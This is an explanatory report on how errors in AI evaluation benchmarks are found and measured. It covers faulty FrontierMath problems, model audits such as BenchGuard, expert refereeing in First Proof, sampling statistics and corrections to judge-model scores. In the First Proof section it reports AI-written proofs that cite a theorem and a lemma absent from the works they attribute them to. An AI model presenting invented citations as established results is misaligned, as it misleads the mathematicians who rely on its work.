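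The original vetting probably missed most of the faulty problems too. If reviewers had caught and repaired half of them, 84% of the problems the mathematicians submitted would have to have been faulty for 42% of the benchmark to still be faulty. If reviewers had discarded that half instead, the figure would be 59%. Both rates seem high for professional mathematicians.

If all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had wrong reference answers, a solver that got every problem right would have scored 62% before the corrections.

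Few outsiders could have found the errors, because Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems. Keeping problems private protects a benchmark from contamination, but it also prevents other mathematicians from checking them.

### Why a second mathematician can miss them

A researcher in the right branch of mathematics needs several hours to solve a typical FrontierMath problem and days to solve the hardest. At ten hours each, solving all 350 again would take 3,500 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. No single person could do it, because the problems cover most of the major branches.

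A reviewer who takes the shortcut of reading the author's solution can easily miss a mistake in it. Suppose an invented problem asks, "In how many ways can eight people split into two teams of four?" The author writes that there are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, and that the other four form the second team. Both statements are true, so a reviewer may well approve the answer of 70, but this counts each split twice, and the correct answer is 35.

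The correct answer is 35, half the author's answer, because the author counted every split twice, once for each team that could have been chosen first. Someone reading the solution may miss the error because the solution omits a step but contains no false statement. A reviewer who solved the problem from scratch would have a better chance of noticing. For example, they could easily list the ways to split four people into teams of two and find three, whereas the author's method gives six.

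Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, blame many lasting benchmark errors on a related habit they call solution fixation. People who build a task get used to their own way of solving it and forget that the instructions leave out some of their choices. Tu and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not test it. It would also explain why reading the solution first is risky, because the reviewer learns the author's unstated choices before noticing that the question omits them.

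Such slips are harder to see when a benchmark records only final answers, because 70 looks as plausible as 35. It is also easy to dismiss solvers' disagreement with the reference answer, because people expect solvers to fail on a very hard benchmark.

Multiple-choice questions can make errors even harder to notice. The audit in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* flagged 19 of the 67 question templates in an earlier benchmark on atmospheric science. Removing those templates raised models' scores by 6 to 18 points when they had to calculate an answer, but by only 2 to 6 points when they chose from a list. A model whose own result was not on the list often picked the nearest option, and could then earn the point without revealing that the reference answer was wrong.

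### A model audit of benchmarks that experts had reviewed

Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, a tool that uses models to look for faults in benchmarks. It works on tasks that solvers complete by writing and running programs. The auditing model receives each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software settings. It works out what the task requires, then checks the other parts against the instructions and against one another, and merges findings that a single fix would resolve.

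The audit first covered ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed over several rounds. It found 12 defects, all of which the creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. A second task asked for a list of drugs written as SMILES, a text code for molecular structure. Its grading script searched the answers for ordinary drug names such as "Foscarnet", so a solver that followed the instructions would have failed.

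To notice either mistake, you need to compare the instructions with two separate programs, as carefully on the hundredth task as on the first. This doesn't require deep scientific knowledge. A model can make the same kind of comparison in mathematics problems. For instance, it can list the conditions that the reference solution uses and check that the question states all of them.

The ScienceAgentBench result does not show how many defects the audit missed, because the only known defects are the ones it found. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a better test because independent experts had already re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues, then asked five models to audit the tasks without seeing the revisions.

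The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of the 24 issues exactly, and the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified 8. Together, the five models identified 20 and came close on three more. They all missed the remaining issue, an ambiguous use of the term "frequency ratio". The three near misses also depended on conventions in the field, where you would expect an expert to have the advantage.

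But the experts had missed things too. In one task, the reference program dropped two samples from the data, which the question didn't mention. All five models flagged this as serious. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the program had a good scientific reason to leave the samples out, but a solver could not have known it. In another task, the experts had added a rule about the answer's format, even though the grader already accepted either format.

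The audit of all 50 tasks cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes.

### False alarms and broken audits

Model audits are cheap to run, but people must spend time sorting through the results. On BIXBench, the five models produced 383 findings, many of them about the same faults. Of these, 272 did not match any of the experts' issues, even partly. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 and judged only 24 to be strong candidates for real errors, covering five distinct cases. The rest were mostly warnings about grading, debatable scientific choices and minor points of clarity.

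They sorted all 272 findings in less than an hour because each one pointed to a specific line of code or text. In research mathematics, an expert may need hours to check a model's claim that a lemma fails in some unusual case. If an audit flagged 120 problems and a quarter of the flags were wrong, experts could spend hours on each of 30 sound problems.

Relying on the auditing model's own labels is not a safe way to reduce this work. BenchGuard has the model rate how serious each finding is and how likely it is to be real. It labels a finding "Confirmed" if the model gives it a probability of at least 80%, before anyone has checked it. Tu and colleagues warn that these probabilities are not calibrated, so there is no reason to expect that 80% of the findings rated at 80% are real. A benchmark builder who looked only at the "Confirmed" findings could miss real errors and still act on false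 ones.

An audit can also break down without anyone noticing. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe what went wrong when they audited five safety benchmarks with two small models. Their method changes the test questions slightly and watches the scores. Some changes, such as new formatting, should make no difference. Others reverse the point of the question and, on most benchmarks, should change the answer. They ran into five kinds of failure:

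- Some changes never reached the model. On two benchmarks, the code that relabelled the answer options had no effect on the text that the model actually received.
- A program that extracted answers could read only 44% of one model's responses, and it counted the rest as wrong.
- Some scoring did not follow the benchmark's own rules. One model's 0.99 on a test of stereotypes looked like near-perfect fairness, but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype.
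- An early version of the error estimates treated each original question and its altered version as unrelated, which made the uncertainty figures unreliable.
- The summary measure gave low marks for good behaviour on a benchmark where a fair model should not change its answer.

They introduced one of these faults while repairing another. The repaired program looked for two words among the model's 50 most probable next words, and usually found neither. It then calculated that changes in format and wording had exactly zero effect. Li and colleagues discovered the fault only because they inspected the underlying probabilities.

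This is a single case study, and its audits did not use models to find faults in mathematics problems, but two of its lessons still apply. If a software fault kept the reference solutions from reaching an auditing model, the model would report no errors in them, and the audit would look clean. Repairs can also introduce new errors, so the 135 corrected FrontierMath problems need checking as much as the originals did.

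### How First Proof referees its problems

Expert review was most careful in the second round of First Proof, which *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The first round, in February, had no formal grading. Mathematicians discussed the models' proofs on a message board, and the organisers soon found that some were nearly impossible to check, according to Moskowitz in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*.

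For the second round, mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. Each problem's author suggested an expert, who refereed the human solution, and some authors revised their solutions as a result. Models also helped screen the candidate problems. One model's search found a paper from which a result quickly followed, and the author withdrew that problem.

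Four AI systems then produced 39 proofs. Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June to grade them. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. They could ask one another to clarify points of mathematics, but each had to reach an independent judgement. An editorial board then used their reports to give each proof one of four grades:

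| Grade | What it means | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the approach | 19 |

The top two grades counted as a pass. To separate minor from major revisions, the editors told the referees to call a revision minor if they would not need to see the correction once a competent mathematician in the field had made it. A correct proof could not be graded below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations.

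The referees caught errors that would be hard to find without knowing the field. One proof quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the result from it in a few lines. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. Another proof relied on a lemma attributed to published work. The referees pointed out that the published work did not contain the lemma, and that a slightly weaker version of it would settle an open conjecture.

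In a third case, a proof about random processes cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere, which allows a negligible set of exceptions. Handling those exceptions was the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have struggled to isolate this error.

The referees did not always agree. One judged a proof in computability theory to be essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions, mainly because some sentences were hard to understand. All three referees of a proof about von Neumann algebras recommended major revisions, but one thought it close to a rejection. The hardest case was a proof about matroids, which generalize the idea of independence in algebra. It relied on a "known" fact that is not in the literature, and the referees debated whether this called for major revisions or a rejection.

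In each of these cases, the referees agreed on whether the proof passed and differed only over how good or bad it was. That is reassuring, though experts, like models, can agree and still be wrong. The project has published the proofs and the referees' reports, so other mathematicians can check the verdicts.

The pass mark is less clear-cut. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system six or seven out of ten and explains that some answers fell close to a "somewhat murky threshold". The editors passed six of that system's answers, and a technical fault left it with no proof for one other problem.

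"Minor revisions" also covered both proofs with a small mathematical error and correct proofs that failed to credit the work they drew on. The rules for First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) have referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. That round also gave negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof.

Checking the proofs took thirty referees two days, which is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half for each proof. Moskowitz reports that some proofs were correct but so oddly written that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

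### Should builders rely on outside experts?

A mathematician who did not help build a benchmark has to rely on each question as written, just as a solver does. Unlike the builders, an outsider also has no reason to protect problems that took time and money to produce. Someone who works in the field also knows which theorems exist, which questions are still open, and what a term usually means.

Models cannot yet be trusted to replace expert judgement. They tend to share one another's mistakes, and even the strictest judge models in QEDBench passed about a third of the proofs that experts failed. On this view, the number of errors in a benchmark that no outside expert has examined is unknown, and having more models check it will not reveal that number.

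The opposing argument is that experts have already missed errors in benchmarks they reviewed, including FrontierMath and ScienceAgentBench. Users had good reason to trust both because of that review, so a label such as "expert-vetted" can do harm if it discourages people from checking further.

Experts are also slow and expensive. At First Proof's rate, 350 problems would take nearly 540 days of expert time. GPT-6 Astra can solve almost all of Tier 4, which covers far more fields than any one reviewer knows, and it can attempt every problem several times. A specialist who spends an afternoon reading the author's solution to a problem may check it less reliably than a model that solves the problem on its own.

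The FrontierMath case is strong evidence against relying on a single round of vetting, but weaker evidence against outside review, because the vetting was part of how Epoch AI built the benchmark. Experts check a problem more rigorously when they solve it before looking at the reference answer, as they did in the audit by Islam and colleagues, than when they read the solution first. FrontierMath shows that involving experts is not enough, but it does not show how many errors this stricter check would miss.

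BIXBench gives a fairer comparison, because experts and models examined the same tasks. The models identified 20 of the experts' 24 issues exactly, so models alone would have left some known faults in place. The models also found five strong candidates for faults that the experts had missed. If all five are real, the experts overlooked roughly one fault for every five they found.

### Who finds an error and who settles it

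Much of the disagreement disappears once you separate finding a suspected error from deciding whether it is real. Models have a clear advantage in finding suspected errors because they can go through a whole benchmark in minutes, compare every part of a problem with every other, and solve many problems from scratch. A false alarm does no damage if someone checks it before changing the benchmark.

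People judged the errors in both main cases. Epoch AI put its problems through human review before it released the corrected version, and ScienceAgentBench confirmed the 12 defects in its own work. Its builders were not outsiders, but their word is good evidence because they had little reason to admit to mistakes they had not made. A builder who rejects a reported error is less convincing, because the rejection protects the builder's own work. Outside experts are most useful in those disputes.

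An expert who makes the final decision on a model's findings can still be misled by its confident explanation of why a problem is wrong, just as a reviewer may follow an author's solution and miss its mistake. In the physics re-grading, every reviewer had seen a preliminary review by AI. One safeguard is to ask experts for their own answer before showing them the model's findings, which takes longer but keeps their view independent.

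Some disputed answers can be checked without an expert. If a reference answer omits a pair of numbers that satisfies the problem, anyone can substitute the pair and see that it works. A short program can settle a dispute over a count if there are only a few thousand cases. Experts are needed when the dispute depends on a definition, a long argument or the state of the literature.

Even experts sometimes cannot determine whether a proof is correct. First Proof's referees spent a long time on the missing step in the matroid proof and had some ideas for filling the gap, but they could not prove the step and concluded only that it was probably true.

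## Which problems should experts check, and how many?

Experts rarely have time to check every problem in a benchmark, so the builder has to choose which ones they check. A random sample shows how common defects are. A targeted search finds more defects per hour but can't show how many remain, so a good audit needs both. Experts can also grade a small sample of responses, and the builder can use those grades to correct a judge model's scores.

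### How large a random sample has to be

Suppose experts check 60 randomly chosen problems and find no defects. If 5% of the benchmark's problems were defective, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A defect rate much above 5% is therefore unlikely, but any lower rate is still plausible.

In general, if n random problems are all sound, the highest defect rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

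1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this limit for clinical trials in which no patient has a side effect. For samples of more than 30, 3/n is a good approximation. It gives 5% for 60 clean problems, 2% for 150 and 1% for 300.

The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly people looked. If experts read only the 60 problem statements, the 5% limit applies to badly worded problems but not to wrong reference answers.

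The limit is lower when experts check a large part of the benchmark. If they check 60 of 100 problems and find them all sound, probably no more than three of the other 40 are defective.

Measuring a defect rate precisely takes many more checks. If experts find three defects in 60 problems, the estimated rate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. To estimate a rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points, experts would have to check about 460 problems from a very large benchmark, or about 240 from a benchmark of 500. Checking 240 problems would take 96 hours at 24 minutes each, the pace in the audit by Islam and colleagues.

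Smaller samples are enough when defects are common. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks from the 1,534 in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark of writing database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68 tasks (34%), so the rate for the whole set is probably between 28% and 40%. BIRD's maintainers later revised the benchmark by hand but left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged.

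### Sampling easy and hard problems separately

Checking only the problems on which models disagree saves expert time but can miss errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a set of product labels for online shopping. About 67% of the labels were wrong where the models disagreed, compared with 2.4% where they agreed. But the models agreed on 89% of the labels, so checking only the disagreements would have missed more than a fifth of all the errors.

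The sample therefore has to include problems on which every model agreed, especially when a model wrote the benchmark, because the model that wrote the problems and the models that solved them may make the same mistakes.

Hard problems need their own sample because defects are concentrated among the problems that strong solvers fail, and a random sample contains few of those. If strong solvers usually fail the same 100 problems in a 500-problem benchmark, a random sample of 60 would include only about 12 of them.

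If experts instead check 60 of each, they might find no defects among the easy problems and 12 among the hard ones, a rate of 20%. To estimate the rate for the whole benchmark, they have to weight each group by its size:

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 20% = 4%.

Dividing the 12 defects by the 120 problems checked would give 10%, which overstates the benchmark's defect rate because hard problems make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the benchmark. Up to 5% of the easy problems, or 20 problems, could also be defective, which is as many as the experts estimate among the hard ones.

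The two samples don't have to be the same size. The estimate for the whole benchmark is most precise when the number of checks in each group is proportional to

M √(e(1 − e)),

where M is the number of problems in the group and e is its expected defect rate. If the builder expects defects in 2% of the 400 easy problems and 20% of the 100 hard ones, about 42% of the checks should go to the hard problems.

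*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into an adaptive procedure. After each check, the procedure updates the expected error rates and the chance that each remaining item will be checked next. It also weights each checked item to compensate for how likely that item was to be chosen. The estimate is then right on average even if the expected rates were inaccurate, as long as every unchecked item could still be chosen.

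Experts can stop checking as soon as the estimate is precise enough. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, reaching a margin of 2 points typically took 603 checks, compared with 4,021 under an earlier method that also allows early stopping. Most mathematics benchmarks are too small for savings on that scale, but the same weighting works for them.

### Finding suspicious problems from response patterns

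A targeted search needs some sign that a particular problem is faulty. Truong and colleagues look for such signs in the results of many models. They build a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, marking right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. If the benchmark measures a single ability, models that get one question right should tend to do well on the others. A question that breaks this pattern may be faulty.

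For example, suppose a reference answer is wrong because the author forgot to divide by 2. The strongest models avoid the mistake, so the grader marks them wrong. Some of the weaker models make the same mistake as the author and are marked correct. Success on this question then correlates negatively with success on the others.

Truong and colleagues ranked questions for expert review by their average tetrachoric correlation with all the others. This measure assumes that each right or wrong result comes from an underlying ability, and estimates how closely the abilities behind two questions are related. Reviewers inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks.

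On one of the nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions (42 of 50) were faulty, and the share was lower on the other eight. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. Correcting such faults can change the ranking of models. For example, DeepSeek-R1 rose sharply in the ranking on the revised GSM8K.

Truong and colleagues also tried using a model for a first pass. They gave OpenAI's o1 each question with its reference answer and several responses, and asked it to judge whether the question was valid and give a short reason that a person could check. They report that 98% of its flags were correct on the first 100 GSM8K questions. That figure is hard to reconcile with a single run. About 30 of the questions were invalid, so even one false flag among 31 would lower the share to 97%.

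More importantly, nearly all of those had grading faults. Only one had a wrong reference answer and only one was ambiguous, so the test shows almost nothing about how well o1 finds wrong answers or ambiguous problems. GSM8K is also easy for strong models, whereas a model that can't solve a research problem is much less likely to notice that the reference answer is wrong.

For the pattern method, Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, whereas MathDuels had 19 from nine companies. The method also needs each model's result on every question, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should have to publish these results.

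### What a targeted search misses

Response patterns can't expose a defect if every model gets the same result. This happens when all the models repeat the author's mistake, or when a wrong reference answer makes them all appear to fail. Response patterns can also make a sound question look suspicious because it needs a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't test.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on seven sets of benchmark questions, including multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K. Their method flags a question if its results are better explained by assuming that stronger models are less likely to match the reference answer. This search would miss any errors in the 1,685 questions they removed beforehand because all the general-purpose models gave the same answer, which left no pattern to analyse.

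The method flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164 questions. About 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong reference answer or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. That is about 710 faulty questions among the flagged and about 550 among the unflagged, so the method missed more than two-fifths of the faulty questions, even without counting any removed at the start. These figures depend mainly on GPT-5.4's verdicts, not those of experts.

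Land and Bikel also tried a simpler method, ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference answer. Of the top 200 questions, 91.5% were mislabelled, compared with 95% under their own method.

Experts can't estimate the overall defect rate from flagged problems alone, because those problems were flagged for looking faulty. If 42 of 50 flagged problems in a benchmark of 1,000 are defective, the overall rate is at least 4.2%, but the other 950 could contain no defects or hundreds. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged problems. If they find three defects in a sample of 100, they can estimate about 28 among all 950. Adding the 42 already found gives about 70 defects, or 7%.

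### Correcting a judge's score

Experts can also check a sample of the judge model's verdicts on solvers' responses. If they measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong responses, they can correct the pass rate it reports:

true rate = (observed pass rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate).

The true acceptance rate is the share of right responses that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of a solver's responses overall, and in the expert sample it accepts 95% of right responses and 15% of wrong ones. The corrected pass rate is (0.60 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or about 56%.

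The formula works because the observed pass rate combines the right and wrong responses that the judge accepts. If 56.25% of the responses are right, the judge accepts 95% of those, which contributes 53.4 percentage points. It also accepts 15% of the 43.75% that are wrong, which contributes 6.6 points, for an observed pass rate of 60%.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapt this correction from a 1978 method for medical screening tests. They point out that an uncorrected judge overrates weak solvers and underrates strong ones. With the rates in this example, the two kinds of error cancel out only when 75% of responses are right. Without the correction, a solver that is right 90% of the time would score 87%.

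The correction removes this bias but adds uncertainty, because the two acceptance rates come from a limited sample. Let p be the observed pass rate among n responses, θ the corrected rate, a the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. If experts measure a on m₁ right responses and f on m₀ wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

√[ p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (a − f).

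If the judge graded 1,000 responses, and the experts graded 100 right and 100 wrong ones, the corrected score has a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. The uncorrected score has a margin of only 3 points, but that score is biased. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of responses, the corrected score's margin would still be about 5 points, because the acceptance rates would still be uncertain.

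The denominator matters most when the judge is poor. If the judge accepts 70% of right responses and 50% of wrong ones, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any sampling error by five.

### Why error rates do not carry over

The correction still works if the share of right responses changes. Lee and colleagues explain that it only requires the judge's acceptance rate for right responses, and its acceptance rate for wrong ones, to be the same as in the expert sample. This requirement is demanding, because wrong proofs of hard problems can be much more convincing than wrong proofs of easy exercises, which often contain obvious mistakes.

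The experts' sample has to come from problems as hard as the ones the judge will grade. Suppose experts measure the judge on easy problems and find that it accepts 95% of right responses and 5% of wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of responses to hard problems, the corrected estimate is that 61% are right. But if it accepts 30% of wrong responses to hard problems, and still 95% of right ones, the true figure is 46%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the correction with separate error rates for different groups of responses.

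The judge's acceptance rates can also differ between solvers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge model Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same acceptance rates for both solvers put Gemma 33 points behind.

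The shared correction also failed in mathematics, a less extreme case than biology, where the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The two solvers were really 0.3 points apart, but the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's error rates for the two solvers differed by an amount small enough to be chance, so a check for unequal rates would not have prevented the mistake.

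Fiedler got more reliable results with another method that uses separate expert grades for each solver. In its simplest form, it adjusts the judge's overall pass rate by the average difference between the experts' grades and the judge's. For example, if experts pass 55% of a random sample and the judge passes 59% of the same responses, an overall rate of 60% becomes 56%. This method was not fully reliable in biology either, where it usually exaggerated Gemma's lead.

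### Why a weak judge saves at most half of the expert work

A judge may save the experts less work than you would expect. In the earlier example, 200 expert grades and 1,000 verdicts from the judge gave a margin of about 6 points. Without the judge, expert grades of 200 random responses would have given a margin of about 7 points.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the solver it grades, no correction can reduce the number of expert grades needed for a given precision by more than half. This is true however many responses the judge grades. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

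- Every verdict is simply right or wrong, and the experts' verdicts are the truth.
- The experts grade a random sample of the solver's responses.
- The correction is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average whatever the judge's error rates are.
- The correction uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The judge's verdicts are correct at least half of the time, but no more often than the solver's responses.

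An example shows why the limit holds. Suppose that a solver gets 900 of 1,000 responses right, and that the judge is also right 90% of the time, so it gives 100 wrong verdicts. The judge is most helpful if all 100 are false rejections. It then accepts 800 responses, all of them right, and rejects 200, of which half are right, so experts can't tell from a rejection alone whether a response is wrong.

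The number of expert grades needed is proportional to the variance, which is x(1 − x) for a group in which a share x of responses is right. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, it is 0 for the accepted responses and 0.25 for the rejected ones, which make up a fifth of the total, so the average is 0.05. Experts must therefore still grade 0.05/0.09, or 56%, as many responses as they would without the judge.

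If a share w of the solver's responses is wrong, the same calculation gives 1 / (2(1 − w)), which is at least half. Other mixtures of errors help less. For example, if all 100 wrong verdicts were false acceptances, the judge would accept everything and its verdicts would be useless. Dorner and colleagues' proof covers the cases in between, as well as judges less accurate than the solver.

In their tests on MMLU and on a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the possible saving was often far below half, and it exceeded half only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

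The twofold limit on savings doesn't apply when judging is much easier than solving, as it is when a judge compares a final answer with a correct reference. If the judge makes a tenth as many errors as the solver, the theoretical limit rises to a twentyfold saving. The ArXivMath judge rarely makes a mistake, so it can save a lot of expert grading.

Using a model as judge reduces expert checking much less for proofs. In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro's verdicts were correct more often than the solvers' proofs, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply. But its acceptance rates under the stricter rubric imply that it would reduce the checking experts need to do by only about a third.

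The same mathematics applies to validators. If 95% of a benchmark's problems are sound, a validator that is right 95% of the time or less can't save more than half of the checks needed to estimate the defect rate. It can still help experts find individual defects.

### What an audit report should disclose

An audit report should first say who did the checking, what qualified them, and whether they had helped build the benchmark, because "expert review" can cover very different people. Truong and colleagues had two licensed medical professionals check the medical questions, a psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment check the mathematics questions, and one of the benchmark's authors check a safety test. For some general questions, they relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

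The report should also say whether the reviewers solved each problem themselves or only read the solution, and how long they spent. It should say whether they saw the reference answer or a model's findings first, because either could have influenced them.

Readers can't interpret a defect rate without knowing how the builder drew the sample. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, is a good example. Its reviewers rechecked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which earlier labels had agreed, without seeing those labels. The paper gives the size of each group, the number sampled from it, and the random seed, so others can draw the same sample.

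The reviewers found two wrong labels, both among 25 tasks sampled from a group of 149. Weighting by group size gives an error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 of the 1,400 tasks, whereas dividing the two errors by the 90 tasks checked would give 2.2%. According to the paper, groups with no observed errors may still contain some. Even the largest sample without errors, 40 tasks, is compatible with an error rate of about 7% in its group.

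If a judge model graded the responses, the report should state whether the scores are corrected. Fiedler also recommends giving the number of expert grades, the judge's error rates for each solver, and the uncertainty in all of these figures.

Finally, the report should explain how the reviewers settled disputes. In the CyberGym audit, the authors re-examined each conflict and made the final decision. In SynthAVE, a single expert settled the disagreements, so we can't tell how often a second expert would have decided differently. Some disputes will remain open, and the report should show how much they could change the defect rate. If reviewers confirm defects in two of 60 problems and can't agree on another five, the defect rate in the sample is between 3% and 12%.
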